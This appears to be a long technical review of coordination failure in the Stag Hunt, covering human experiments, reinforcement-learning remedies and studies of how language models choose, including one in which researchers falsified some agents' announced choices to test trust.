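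Al-Ubaydli attributes some of the gap to risk attitude. People who hunted hare in the first round were more risk-averse in their choices between lotteries, so a group that created a hare precedent was already more inclined towards hare. Risk attitude made no detectable difference, however, in Al-Ubaydli's experiment with Jones and Weel, which used fixed pairs. The gap may also exist because the median revealed more about people's choices in the all-human groups, where a hare median meant that at least four of seven people had chosen hare. In the other groups, everyone knew that computers had produced the median, so it was poor evidence about the two people who remained. The 30 points may therefore understate how much a precedent matters when it reveals something about the partners.

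### When the payoffs change

*Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games* (Duffy and Fehr, 2014) reports an experiment in which precedents had little influence once the payoffs changed. Participants played in groups of ten, in changing pairs. If both players hunted stag, they earned 20 cents each, and if both hunted hare, they earned 10. A player who hunted stag alone earned nothing. After roughly every 30 rounds, the experimenters changed the payoff for hunting hare when the other player hunted stag. At 10 or 15 cents the game was a Stag Hunt, and at 25 or 30 cents it was a Prisoner's Dilemma.

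In the groups that began with T at 30, cooperation fell below 10%. When T dropped to 10, 90% of players chose stag in the next round, and the rate averaged 99% until T changed again. In the groups that began with T at 10, the rate fell from 100% to 40% as soon as T rose to 30, and soon fell further. Players' expectations changed along with their behaviour. They evidently did not take a partner's defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma as a sign of what that partner would do in a Stag Hunt.

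History seemed to matter more in one of the four groups that switched from T = 25 to T = 15, where stag has a threshold of two thirds. In the other three groups, 70% or 80% of players chose stag in the first round after the switch, and stag averaged between 78% and 91% over the following rounds. In this one, 40% chose stag in the first round, and stag averaged 9% over the following rounds.

Cooperation had collapsed in all four groups before the switch, so a bad precedent alone doesn't explain the exception. In the first round of the experiment, before any group had a history, only one of the exceptional group's ten members cooperated, compared with between four and seven in each of the others. Its members may have been warier from the start, which is the kind of difference that Al-Ubaydli's random precedents were meant to rule out.

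### Keeping the same partner

People hunt stag more often if they know they will stay with one partner. Devetag and Ortmann describe an experiment by Clark and Sefton in which 60% of players with a fixed partner chose stag in the first round, compared with 30% of those whose partners would change. Nobody had played yet, so the players with a fixed partner must have been thinking about later rounds.

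When the same two players hunt together repeatedly, as in the experiment that Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel ran, a successful first attempt at stag can raise their payoffs in every later round. Suppose each player gets 1000 points for hunting stag together, 800 for hunting hare and 0 for hunting stag alone. Over ten rounds, an attempt at stag is worthwhile if its chance of success is at least 29%, compared with 80% in a single hunt. Even a failed attempt may persuade a fixed partner to hunt stag next time. A player who changes partners gives up the same 800 points when an attempt fails, but any benefit goes mostly to whoever meets that partner next.

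### When everyone has to join in

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's best-known experiment, from 1990, used a minimum-effort game, in which the person who does least determines what the whole group achieves. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7. In the main version, each earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Everyone gets $1.30 if all choose 7, and $0.70 if all choose 1. A player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 gets $0.10. If all players choose the same number, nobody gains by changing only their own. Each step up costs a player $0.10 without raising the group's minimum, and each step down saves $0.10 but loses $0.20 by lowering the minimum. The game therefore has seven equilibria in which nobody randomises, one for each level of effort. The best is for everyone to choose 7, whatever the size of the group.

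If players consider only efforts of 7 and 1, the game is a Stag Hunt in which hunting stag succeeds only if everyone does it. Choosing 7 is worthwhile if the chance that all the others choose it is at least one half, so in a pair neither action is risk-dominant. In a group of n people who each independently choose 7 with probability q, the chance that all of a player's n − 1 partners choose 7 is qⁿ⁻¹.

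| Group size | Lowest q at which 7 is worthwhile | Chance that all the others choose 7, if q = 90% | Average payoff from 7, if q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 90% | $1.18 |
| 3 | 71% | 81% | $1.07 |
| 7 | 89% | 53% | $0.74 |
| 16 | 95% | 21% | $0.35 |

An effort of 1 earns $0.70 in every row. A player who thinks that each of the others is 90% reliable should therefore choose 7 in a group of seven and 1 in a group of 16, although the payoffs are the same. Players who expect others to make this calculation also have a reason to think them less reliable, which makes choosing 7 even less attractive.

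The groups of 14 to 16 people in the experiment quickly fell to the lowest effort, and several other teams later got the same result with groups of 6 to 14. In some sessions, Van Huyck and colleagues temporarily removed the cost of choosing more than the group's minimum, and effort soon rose to 7. Effort collapsed again when they restored the cost, so even a run of complete success was not a strong enough precedent to keep it high. Pairs reached the best outcome when they stayed together but not when partners changed, so group size is only part of the explanation.

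Devetag and Ortmann report that Roberto Weber got larger groups to coordinate by starting with small ones, adding people slowly, and making sure the newcomers knew how well the group had done. Ellingsen and Östling cite a review by Camerer and Weber, which found that messages can also bring even large groups to the best outcome, but only if everyone sends one and everyone knows what the others have sent. One silent member can be enough to prevent this, because even if 14 of a player's 15 partners have made completely convincing promises, an effort of 7 is worthwhile only if the last partner is at least 50% likely to choose it.

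### How common coordination failure is

Devetag and Ortmann think coordination failure is probably rare, both in experiments and in ordinary life. They base this on the many ways experimenters have helped people reach the best equilibrium, such as letting them talk, keeping partners together and making it cheaper to try different choices. They argue that most of these changes make the laboratory more like ordinary life, where people can usually talk and see what others do.

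This is a good argument against treating the early failures as typical, but a long list of remedies doesn't show how often real groups have them. Devetag and Ortmann admit that a survey of experiments can hardly settle how widespread failure is, and they would like researchers to base payoffs on data from real situations. The remedies also fail in some conditions. Messages had little effect in Clark and colleagues' second game, and the minimum-effort groups stopped following their good precedent as soon as effort became costly again. In the Barcelona and Manchester experiments, senders had to announce one action or the other, but people outside the laboratory can stay silent and wait for someone else to speak first.

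Without such help, failure is common. Most of the two-player sessions that Silva collected ended with at least half the players hunting hare, and large groups in the minimum-effort game do worse. Devetag and Ortmann's conclusion is most plausible for a few people who can talk before they commit and expect to deal with each other again, like Hume's two neighbours with a meadow to drain. If Hume's thousand people faced the payoffs of the minimum-effort game and needed everybody's help, it would make sense for any of them to start digging only if each of the others was at least about 99.93% likely to help.

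## Why reinforcement-learning agents often settle on hare

Software agents that learn by trial and error can also fail to coordinate on stag. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy (the probabilities with which it chooses each action) to favor actions that brought higher rewards. Researchers often train agents by self-play, in which an agent's partners are copies of itself or other agents learning at the same time. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, explain why this works so well in two-player games like Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, no opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy, so it doesn't matter which one training finds. But in the Stag Hunt, the hare equilibrium gives every player a lower payoff than the stag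 equilibrium.

### Following the gradient

Suppose two agents play stag with probabilities θ₁ and θ₂. The first agent's average payoff is

U₁ = θ₁θ₂R + θ₁(1 − θ₂)S + (1 − θ₁)θ₂T + (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)P.

A policy-gradient method changes θ₁ in whichever direction raises U₁, by an amount proportional to the slope. The slope is the average payoff from stag minus that from hare, or

K(θ₂ − p\*),

where p\* is the belief threshold and K is the optimisation premium, the sum of the two deviation losses. With a learning rate η, which sets the size of each step, the updates are

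θ₁ ← θ₁ + ηK(θ₂ − p\*)

θ₂ ← θ₂ + ηK(θ₁ − p\*),

with both probabilities kept between 0 and 1. Each agent therefore moves towards stag only while its partner's probability of stag is above the threshold. If both agents start above it, they climb to stag together, and if both start below it, they sink to hare.

The outcome is harder to work out when one agent starts above p\* and the other below it. Adding the two updates shows that each step multiplies θ₁ + θ₂ − 2p\* by 1 + ηK, so the sum moves away from 2p\*. Subtracting them shows that each step multiplies the gap between the agents by 1 − ηK, so the gap shrinks if the steps are small. The agents end up at stag if they start above the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 2p\*, and at hare if they start below it.

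In the hunt with payoffs of 1000, 800 and 0, p\* is 0.8 and K is 1000. If η is 0.0001 and the agents start out choosing stag with probabilities 0.95 and 0.70, one update lowers the first agent's probability to 0.94, because its partner's is below p\*, and raises the second's to 0.715, because the first's is above p\*. Their sum rises from 1.65 to 1.655. By the time the second agent reaches 0.8, the first has fallen only to about 0.91, and both then climb to 1. If the second agent had started at 0.60, the sum would have been 1.55, and the first agent would have fallen below 0.8 before the second reached it.

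If every pair of starting probabilities is equally likely, the chance of reaching stag is the area of the unit square above that line. When the basin of stag, β, is at most one half, this region is a triangle with two perpendicular sides of length 2β, so the chance is 2β². When β is 0.2, the chance is 8%.

| Basin of stag (β) | Both agents start above the threshold: β² | Exact gradients lead to stag: 2β² | At least one starts above: 1 − (1 − β)² |
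|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 2% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 8% | 36% |
| 0.33 | 11% | 22% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 75% |

*Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) proves the upper bound in the last column. The bound is loose because reaching stag requires at least one agent above the threshold, but having one doesn't guarantee it. *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (Liu and Fang, 2023) gives the probability of reaching stag as β², which is too low because it leaves out the starts where the more willing agent leads the other to hunt stag too.

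Real agents usually adjust the parameters of a neural network rather than the probabilities themselves, which bends the dividing line. But as long as each agent moves in small steps towards the action that currently has the higher expected payoff, two agents that start above the threshold still reach stag and two that start below it still reach hare. The chance must therefore lie between the figures in the second and fourth columns.

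When hare is risk-dominant, evenly spread starts also overstate how often untrained agents with no preference reach stag. Two such agents each play stag half the time, so their probabilities of playing stag sum to 1. That is below 2p\*, so exact gradients always take them to hare. The coin-toss test for risk dominance also assumes a partner who chooses at random, but here the partner actually starts that way.

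Tang and colleagues also trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. Their agents played a ten-round hunt in which a shared stag gave 4, hare gave 3 against a stag hunter and 1 against another hare hunter, and hunting stag alone earned −5, −20, −50 or −100. With these payoffs, stag's basin shrinks from 0.14 to 0.01 as the penalty grows. The agents rarely reached joint stag, and did so less often under harsher penalties, as the formula predicts. However, each game had only ten training runs, too few to measure chances as small as the formula gives (4% for the mildest penalty and 0.02% for the harshest).

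### Caring about the partner's reward

An early remedy was to change what the agents want. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, trained agents on a mixture of their own reward and their partner's:

(1 − w) × own reward + w × partner's reward.

In the hunt with payoffs of 1000, 800 and 0, this lowers an agent's belief threshold from 0.8 to 0.8(1 − w), or 0.4 for an agent that weights both rewards equally. The dividing line then moves to where the agents' starting probabilities add up to the sum of their thresholds.

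| Agents with w = 0.5 | Thresholds | Share of starts that lead to stag |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.8 and 0.8 | 8% |
| One | 0.4 and 0.8 | 32% |
| Both | 0.4 and 0.4 | 68% |

A developer who controls only one of the two agents can still make stag more likely by making that agent prosocial, and the agent earns more if the pair reaches stag. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that raising w, the weight an agent puts on its partner's reward, in either agent always enlarges the set of starting points from which the pair learns to play stag. They also prove that if w is high enough in just one agent, the pair learns stag from any starting point. In this hunt, that requires w = 1, which means the agent gives no weight to its own reward. Such agents can learn to hurt themselves without helping the pair as a whole, so Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly avoided them and used w = 0.5 in their experiments.

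In their simulations of the two-player game, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. In a five-agent version where four agents each played only with a central fifth, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group reached stag. When all five played with each other, making one agent prosocial had little effect. In a minimum-effort game like the one Van Huyck and colleagues gave to people, the agents coordinated poorly on the best outcome even when all five were prosocial.

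Peysakhovich and Lerer then tested games in which hunting takes a series of moves and the agents learn from screen pixels. In one, two agents walked around a five-by-five grid. Plants were worth 1 point each, a stag was worth 5 to each agent if both stepped on it at once, and an agent who met it alone lost points. A single prosocial agent helped little because the stag chased whichever agent was nearest. During early random exploration, the chased agent usually met the stag alone, and even a prosocial agent learned from this to keep away. In another game, agents could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it ripened and gave 2 points to both. One prosocial agent helped in this game because random wandering often led agents to ripe plants, and an agent could easily learn to wait once its partner waited.

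The belief threshold can't explain this difference because it applies to agents that can choose "hunt stag" as a single action, and these agents first had to discover how to hunt. In a version where the stag ran away, agents never learned to hunt it even with moderate penalties, because they so rarely stepped on it together by accident.

Prosocial rewards have other drawbacks. A partner can exploit a prosocial agent if part of the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The partner's reward also adds noise when the agent has little influence over it, which slows learning. And if the partner won't adapt, a prosocial agent may keep hunting stag alone when a selfish one would sensibly switch to hare. Liu and Fang add that the method requires access to the partner's rewards, which a developer may not have.

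### Practising on other games

Tang and colleagues kept the agents selfish but trained them on altered versions of the game. Their method, reward randomisation, has four steps:

1. Draw several sets of rewards at random.
2. Train a separate pair of agents on each set.
3. Test every pair in the original game and keep the best.
4. If necessary, train that pair further on the original rewards.

A pair of agents can learn to hunt stag in a game whose payoffs make this easy. For example, if the four payoffs are independent random numbers from −1 to 1, stag is the better choice in a quarter of the games, whatever the partner does. Once both agents hunt stag reliably, neither has a reason to stop when the original payoffs return.

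Tang and colleagues prove that N such games produce at least one stag-hunting pair with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ. For ten games that is 99.4%, however small the basin of stag is in the original game. Restarting ordinary training is much less efficient. With an 8% chance of success per run, ten restarts succeed at least once 57% of the time. In the hunt where a lone stag hunter gets −100, it would take about 3,600 restarts to have a 50% chance of at least one success.

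For games with many moves, Tang and colleagues changed only the rewards for a few events. In a grid game called Monster-Hunt, agents got 5 points each for catching a monster together and 2 for eating an apple, and lost 2 for meeting the monster alone. Some of the altered games made apples worthless or removed the penalty. The method consistently found a higher-scoring strategy than six alternatives, including several designed to make agents explore more. In some runs, agents learned to stand together in a corner and wait for the monster. The best pairs met first and then chased it side by side.

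The researchers also tested reward randomisation on a two-player version of the online game Agar.io, in which players grow by eating smaller cells. Two players can surround prey together, but the larger one may then eat its partner. In a setting with no penalty for losing mass, reward randomisation with further training reached an average reward of 8.9. The best of an equal number of ordinary training runs reached 3.3, so the improvement wasn't due only to having more attempts. In the standard setting the gap was much smaller, 4.3 against 3.8. These averages come from only three repetitions.

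The Agar.io agents also showed how altered rewards can go wrong. When the two agents shared all their rewards and had no penalty for shrinking, the smaller one learned to wait in a corner for the larger one to eat it. This form of cooperation earned less than hunting together, so the method has to test each pair in the original game before keeping it.

Reward randomisation needs a short list of rewards to vary and a developer who can train both agents, change their rewards and decide which outcome counts as best. A pair that has learned always to hunt stag may also do badly with an unfamiliar partner. To address this, Tang and colleagues trained a new agent against a mixture of the strategies they had found. In Monster-Hunt, this agent made about 21 joint catches on average with a partner that favoured joint hunting and about three with one that ate only apples. This approach only works when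 the agent can watch its partner for a while before committing itself, which it can't do in a single hunt.

### Learning from partners who already hunt stag

An agent that joins an existing group can learn to play stag more easily if the group already does. If the partner in the simple hunt always plays stag, θ₂ is 1 and the slope for θ₁ is 200 at every step, so any learner reaches stag. But developers usually train an agent in simulation, before it meets its partners.

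Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, observationally augmented self-play, adds to that simulation a small sample of what members of the group did in particular situations. During self-play, the agents still learn from rewards, but training also pushes them towards the recorded choices. In the simple hunt, records of stag hunters would raise both θ₁ and θ₂ even while the payoffs were pulling them down, and the pair could cross the dividing line.

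Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the idea on an eight-by-eight grid with plants worth 1 point and a stag worth 5 to each agent if they caught it together. Agents lost no points for stepping on the stag alone. Even so, agents trained by ordinary self-play did not learn to hunt stag together in any of the runs. With a moderate number of observations, the agents often learned to hunt stag and did well with their new partners. Agents that only imitated the observations, without learning from rewards, did not. In a traffic game with ten agents, a newcomer could learn from 20 observations which side of the road the others drove on.

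The method assumes that the partners already follow a stable convention. To get any stag hunters for the test, Lerer and Peysakhovich had to train them on different rewards, where plants were worth nothing and hunting alone earned a small bonus. So observation can spread stag hunting to newcomers, but something else has to start it. If the group hunts hare, the method will teach the newcomer to hunt hare.

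### Rules built to select the better equilibrium

Which equilibrium is stochastically stable depends on how players adjust their actions, so a designer can choose an adjustment rule that leads to the preferred equilibrium. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) extends such rules from one-shot games to games with several stages. At each stage, the agents estimate the long-run value of every combination of actions, then apply the rule as if those values were payoffs in a one-shot game.

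Under log-linear learning, agents revise their choices one at a time. The revising agent usually picks the better reply to what the others are doing, and mistakes that would lose it more payoff are less likely. In a symmetric two-player Stag Hunt, this rule selects the risk-dominant equilibrium.

Jason Marden and colleagues designed a different rule, which gives each agent a "mood". A content agent nearly always repeats its last action. A discontent agent chooses at random, then becomes content with a probability that depends on its payoff. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, that probability is ε to the power of one minus the payoff, where ε is a small number. On that scale, the hunt's payoffs of 1000, 800 and 0 become 1, 0.8 and 0. With ε at 0.01, two discontent agents who happen to hunt stag together are both certain to become content. If they happen to hunt hare together, each becomes content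 with a probability of about 40%, so both do only about 16% of the time. The smaller ε is, the more strongly this favours stag. The rule doesn't factor in what an agent would lose if its partner let it down, which is what makes hare risk-dominant.

Zhang and colleagues compared log-linear learning with Marden's rule in a two-stage hunt where each agent received 3.75 if both hunted stag in both stages. They describe hare as risk-dominant in this game. Over 100 runs of 10,000 updates each, log-linear learning settled on hare and Marden's rule settled on stag.

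This is the most direct way to get the better equilibrium, but every agent has to follow the rule, observe what the others do and keep an estimate for every combination of actions. Keeping these estimates quickly becomes impractical as agents are added. Zhang and colleagues' guarantees apply only in the very long run and don't specify how long that is. Marden's rule maximises the agents' total payoff even when the outcome that does so is not an equilibrium, so in a Prisoner's Dilemma it can make an agent cooperate when defecting would give it a higher payoff.

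### Agents that seek or avoid risk

Liu and Fang tried to get agents to choose stag without sharing rewards or designing a rule for all the agents. Ordinary agents learn the average reward of each action, and early in training the average for stag is low because partners often fail to join. Liu and Fang's agents learn the range of rewards each action might bring, and add a bonus for actions whose range has a high upper end.

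A simpler version shows why this helps. Suppose an agent averages only the better half of the possible outcomes. In the hunt with payoffs of 1000, 800 and 0, a partner who plays stag 40% of the time makes that average 800 for stag, the same as for hare. The probability of the partner playing stag at which the agent is indifferent has therefore fallen from 0.8 to 0.4. Liu and Fang's bonus keeps all the outcomes but gives the better ones more weight, and it fades during training so that the agents eventually judge actions by their ordinary average again. They report stable coordination in a repeated Stag Hunt. The drawback is that an optimistic agent loses more while it is learning if its partners never switch to stag.

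*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that dislike risk and that choose better actions more often without always choosing the best one. A formula represents the dislike of risk by giving bad outcomes extra weight. This can be read equivalently as the agent disliking gambles or as it acting as though its partner were less reliable than experience suggests. People's hare choices are hard to interpret because they too could reflect either attitude, but here the researchers set the attitude themselves.

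Their agents moved around a nine-by-nine grid, picked up a "stag" or a "hare" and then interacted. Two stags paid 4 each, two hares paid 2 each, and in a mismatch the stag holder got 0 and the hare holder 2. The belief threshold for these payoffs is exactly one half, so neither action is risk-dominant, although Gonzales and colleagues call hare risk-dominant. Two features of the experiment favour hare all the same. Hares lay close to where the agents started while stags were in the corners, so a failed stag hunt also wasted time. And risk aversion raises the threshold. With the risk-aversion parameter in their formula set to 1, it rises from 0.50 to 0.88. (The paper's definition treats larger values of this parameter as more risk-averse, but its description of the experiments treats smaller values that way.)

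The less risk-averse agents settled on stag, and each pair earned a combined return of nearly 60 per episode. The most risk-averse settled on hare and earned about 20. Gonzales and colleagues then made one partner err by sometimes replacing its chosen action with a fixed one. As errors became more common, the stag hunters' return fell sharply, while the hare hunters kept most of theirs.

This is a real trade-off, but the comparison makes hare look somewhat better than it is, because the main results show the share of its own error-free return that each pair kept. A pair that earns 60 without errors can lose two thirds of its return and still match a pair that earns 20 and loses nothing. Whether caution gives a higher return therefore depends on how often partners err. The experiment also used only one random starting point per setting. Since the starting point can determine which equilibrium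 agents reach, more runs would be needed to say how reliably risk aversion leads to hare.

Caution looked better in a second game, Overcooked, in which two agents make soup in a shared kitchen. Moderately risk-averse agents earned about as much as the others when both partners behaved normally. When one partner took the wrong action 30% of the time, the moderately risk-averse agents kept 60% to 80% of their return, while less cautious agents kept under 40%. Overcooked has no safe option like the hare, so cautious agents still had to cooperate, and caution could improve how they did it.

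### When slow learning and mistakes favour stag

Another model from 2026 seems to contradict the theory in which rare mistakes lead to hare. In *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026), two agents who don't know the payoffs start by choosing stag half the time. After each round, an agent raises the probability p of the action it has just taken:

new p = p + a(1 − p) × (total earned from that action so far) / (rounds so far × payoff of a shared stag).

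The learning rate, a, ranges from just above 0 to 1. Hunting hare yields a payoff of 1 whatever the partner does, hunting stag alone yields 0, and in the main results a shared stag yields 4.

The fastest learners, with a = 1, hunted stag in about half of the 1,000 simulated runs. When both agents had a = 0.1, they did so in about 90%. Fast learners also hunted stag more often when they mistakenly did the opposite of what they intended 20% to 30% of the time than when they made no mistakes. More frequent mistakes removed this benefit. Slow learners could tolerate mistakes up to about half the time.

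Fast learners can start to turn away from stag in the first round. There is a one-in-four chance that both agents hunt stag, in which case each one's probability of hunting stag jumps to 1 and stays there. But if an agent hunts hare, that probability drops from 50% to 37.5%, which makes a later joint hunt less likely. An agent that hunts stag alone learns nothing, because it earns nothing. A slow learner's probability drops only to 48.75% after it hunts hare, so a slow pair has many more chances to find out what a shared stag is worth.

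The payoffs explain most of the apparent conflict with the older theory. When a shared stag is worth four hares, the belief threshold is one quarter, so stag is risk-dominant. With these payoffs, in a group of ten players who make best replies, as in the model by Kandori and colleagues, it would take three mistakes to move the group from hare to stag and seven to move it back, so rare mistakes would favour stag there too.

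Very slow learners in the new model even seem to drift towards the risk-dominant action. While both agents still choose at random, they hunt stag together in a quarter of the rounds, and each hunts hare in half of them. Stag therefore earns an average of 4 × ¼ = 1 per round and hare earns ½, so a very slow learner drifts towards stag. The averages are equal when a shared stag is worth two hares, which is also where the risk-dominant action changes. With payoffs of 1000 and 800, stag would earn 250 per round and hare 400, so very slow learners would drift towards hare.

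Mistakes also have a different role in the two theories. In the older models, players already know which action is the better reply, and mistakes are so rare that only their relative likelihood matters. In the new one, an agent that errs a quarter of the time is exploring, which helps agents that have not yet learned the payoff from stag. Neither result implies that mistakes favour stag or hare in general.

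*Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* compares the model with an experiment in which 45 pairs of people learned the rewards as they played. Both partners reached the stag in 56% of 5,186 rounds and the hare in 27%, and they split up in the rest. The comparison is loose because each person could watch their partner move on the screen and change direction, whereas the simulated agents had to choose without seeing each other.

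## What language models choose, and what the tests can show

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue or respond to text. Unlike a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns the payoffs by playing, it reads them in a prompt, the experimenter's text that describes the game and asks for a choice. If the game is repeated, each new prompt adds what happened in earlier rounds. The model's training has already ended, so during the game it can learn about its partner only from that text.

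Such experiments are cheap. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, spent $1,950 on 51,906 plays of 38 games by 25 models from seven developers. Two of the games were Stag Hunts:

| | R | S | T | P | Belief threshold | Basin of stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Standard" hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| "Risky" hunt | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

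Hare is risk-dominant in both games, so the two criteria select different equilibria. The prompts described the payoffs in sentences and labeled the actions with neutral letters, such as J and F.

However, each model knew from the start that it would play ten rounds with the same partner, which makes trying stag much less risky. By the same calculation as for people in fixed pairs, trying stag is worthwhile if the partner is at least 10% likely to start with stag in the standard hunt, or 14% in the risky one. So a model could hunt stag in these games without being very confident in its partner.

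### Scores that count hare as success

Affonso does not report how often any model chose stag in either hunt. The paper instead gives a coordination rate, the share of rounds in which both players made the same choice, averaged over six games. It ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 across the 25 models, a range Affonso describes as convergence. But in a Stag Hunt, two models that always hunt hare would have the same coordination rate as two that always hunt stag, so the score can't distinguish the equilibria that the game is supposed to test.

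The other four games make the score even harder to interpret. In one of them, matching pennies, one player wins by matching and the other by differing. Two players who randomise as theory recommends match only half the time, so if the six games count equally, a pair that played all of them perfectly would score about 0.92. Affonso has made the round-by-round choices public, so anyone could calculate the stag rate.

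Even that rate would mean different things for different models, because they faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other and copies of themselves, five times per pairing. The nine most capable models played only against programmed strategies, facing each one once. In the coordination games, these programs always chose one option, always chose the other, or alternated between them. After a few rounds, a model playing such a program has little uncertainty about what its partner will do, and the task is to spot a pattern.

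In Affonso's tests, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates come from ten other games, mainly Prisoner's Dilemmas and public-goods games, in which a player can usually gain by not cooperating. GPT-5 Nano's low rate therefore doesn't show that it would choose hare in a Stag Hunt. In Duffy and Fehr's experiment, people who had almost stopped cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma switched to stag as soon as the payoffs changed to those of a Stag Hunt.

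The study's measure of risk-taking is no better a guide to whether a model would hunt stag. Twenty of the 25 models scored below 0.09 on it, but the measure comes from Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and the risky choice is to keep going straight. Going straight succeeds only if the other driver gives way, whereas hunting stag succeeds only if the partner also hunts stag, so a model that always gives way in Chicken might still hunt stag reliably.

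*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores payoffs instead of matches. Its efficiency score compares what models earn in the Stag Hunt and three other games with the most and least they could have earned. Two players therefore score higher if both hunt stag than if both hunt hare, but hunting hare can still score well. With payoffs of 1000, 800 and 0, a pair that always hunts hare earns 80% of the maximum. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models are more inclined to cooperate than people are, but from the results of several games combined. Their Stag Hunt prompt also tells the model to act as a human player, so its choice may be a prediction of what people would do.

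### Varying the payoffs

Testing whether a model responds to risk requires games with different thresholds, because a model that always picks the action with the highest possible payoff would hunt stag at any threshold. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) varied the threshold for three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They kept R at 10 and P at 5, and combined every whole-number value of S from 0 to 10 with every whole-number value of T from 5 to 15. This gave 121 games, of which 25 are Stag Hunts, with belief thresholds from 1/6 (S = 4, T = 5) to 5/6 (S = 0, T = 9). Stag is risk-dominant in ten of the Stag Hunts, hare in ten, and neither in five.

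This is the right kind of design, but the analysis focuses on whether models resemble people across all 121 games. People cooperated 48% of the time, Llama 40%, Qwen 57% and Mistral 72%. Cera Palatsi and colleagues find that Llama came closest to the human pattern of cooperating more when S was at least as large as T and less when T was larger than R. Neither condition occurs in a Stag Hunt, where S is always below T and T below R. Llama could therefore match this pattern without responding to the threshold in any Stag Hunt.

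Mistral cooperated more wherever T was no larger than R, a region that includes all 25 Stag Hunts. Cera Palatsi and colleagues suggest that it pursues the highest possible reward, which would lead it to choose stag however risky that was. Qwen's choices closely followed the Nash equilibrium. That tells us what it chose in a Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one equilibrium, but not in a Stag Hunt, where joint stag and joint hare are both equilibria.

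The human data have a similar limitation. They come from more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona, and the original researchers sorted these players into five types. "Optimists" cooperate if R is above T, "pessimists" if S is above P and "envious" players if S is at least T. "Trustful" players always cooperate, and the rest choose at random. If people followed these rules exactly, 43% of them would hunt stag whatever the threshold, made up of the optimists, the trustful and half of the random players. But Dal Bó and colleagues found that people's choices depend strongly on the basin once they have some experience. Closely matching the festival data is therefore not evidence that a model will respond to the basin as experienced players do.

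The model's choices also depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. When Cera Palatsi and colleagues told Llama to reply with just the letter of its choice, its cooperation looked almost random. The human-like pattern emerged only after the researchers had Llama reason step by step and used Qwen to discard answers with faulty logic. Those steps reduce noise, but the filtered choices may differ from what Llama would do as an agent without a filter.

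### When three of five must hunt

Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, moved to groups and tested what happens when some agents' announcements are false. Each group consisted of copies of one of seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. A hare was worth 2. Stag paid 4 if enough agents hunted it and 0 otherwise. The paper calls the outcome in which everyone hunts hare risk-dominant whenever success takes at least two hunters, but against partners who toss coins this depends on how many hunters the group needs. For five agents:

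| Stag hunters needed | How likely each of the others must be to hunt stag | Average payoff of stag if the others toss coins | Better reply to coin-tossers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 3.75 | Stag |
| 3 | 39% | 2.75 | Stag |
| 4 | 61% | 1.25 | Hare |
| 5 | 84% | 0.25 | Hare |

Liu and colleagues' main results are for groups of five that need three stag hunters. An agent who hunts stag then needs at least two of the other four to join, which has an 11 in 16 chance of happening if each is equally likely to choose either option. At those odds, stag is the better reply, and it also gives the best joint outcome, so a group that hunts stag isn't choosing reward over safety. Only the groups that needed four or five hunters would test whether agents make that choice.

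The agents also took turns, and each one saw what the earlier ones had announced. This removes much of the doubt that makes a Stag Hunt difficult, since the fourth agent can count how many of the first three chose stag. To bring doubt back, the researchers reversed the choices of some agents. If such an agent chose stag, the others saw "hare" with a made-up justification, and hare also counted as its choice for the payoffs. The agents did not know that this could happen.

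| Agents whose choices were reversed | Rounds in which at least three agents originally chose stag | Rounds in which the hunt succeeded after the reversals |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 97% | 97% |
| Four of five | 78% | 12% |

Most of the fall to 12% results from the reversals themselves, not from a loss of trust. If all five agents choose stag and the experimenter reverses four of those choices, only one agent hunts stag. With four reversals, the hunt can succeed only if at least two of the reversed agents chose hare. The 78% is the better guide to what the models chose, and it shows a much smaller decline.

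Sensible agents would show some decline. If everyone picks stag and four choices are reversed, the record shows one stag hunter in five, well below the 39% that makes stag worthwhile. Liu and colleagues found that the agents' choices often agreed with simple rules that estimate the share of stag hunters from the visible reports and compare it with the threshold, but this doesn't show that the models calculate a threshold. The 97% also isn't a true baseline, because every five-agent group had at least one reversed agent. The games lasted at most four rounds, so we don't know whether trust would have fallen further in longer games.

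### One word before the hunt

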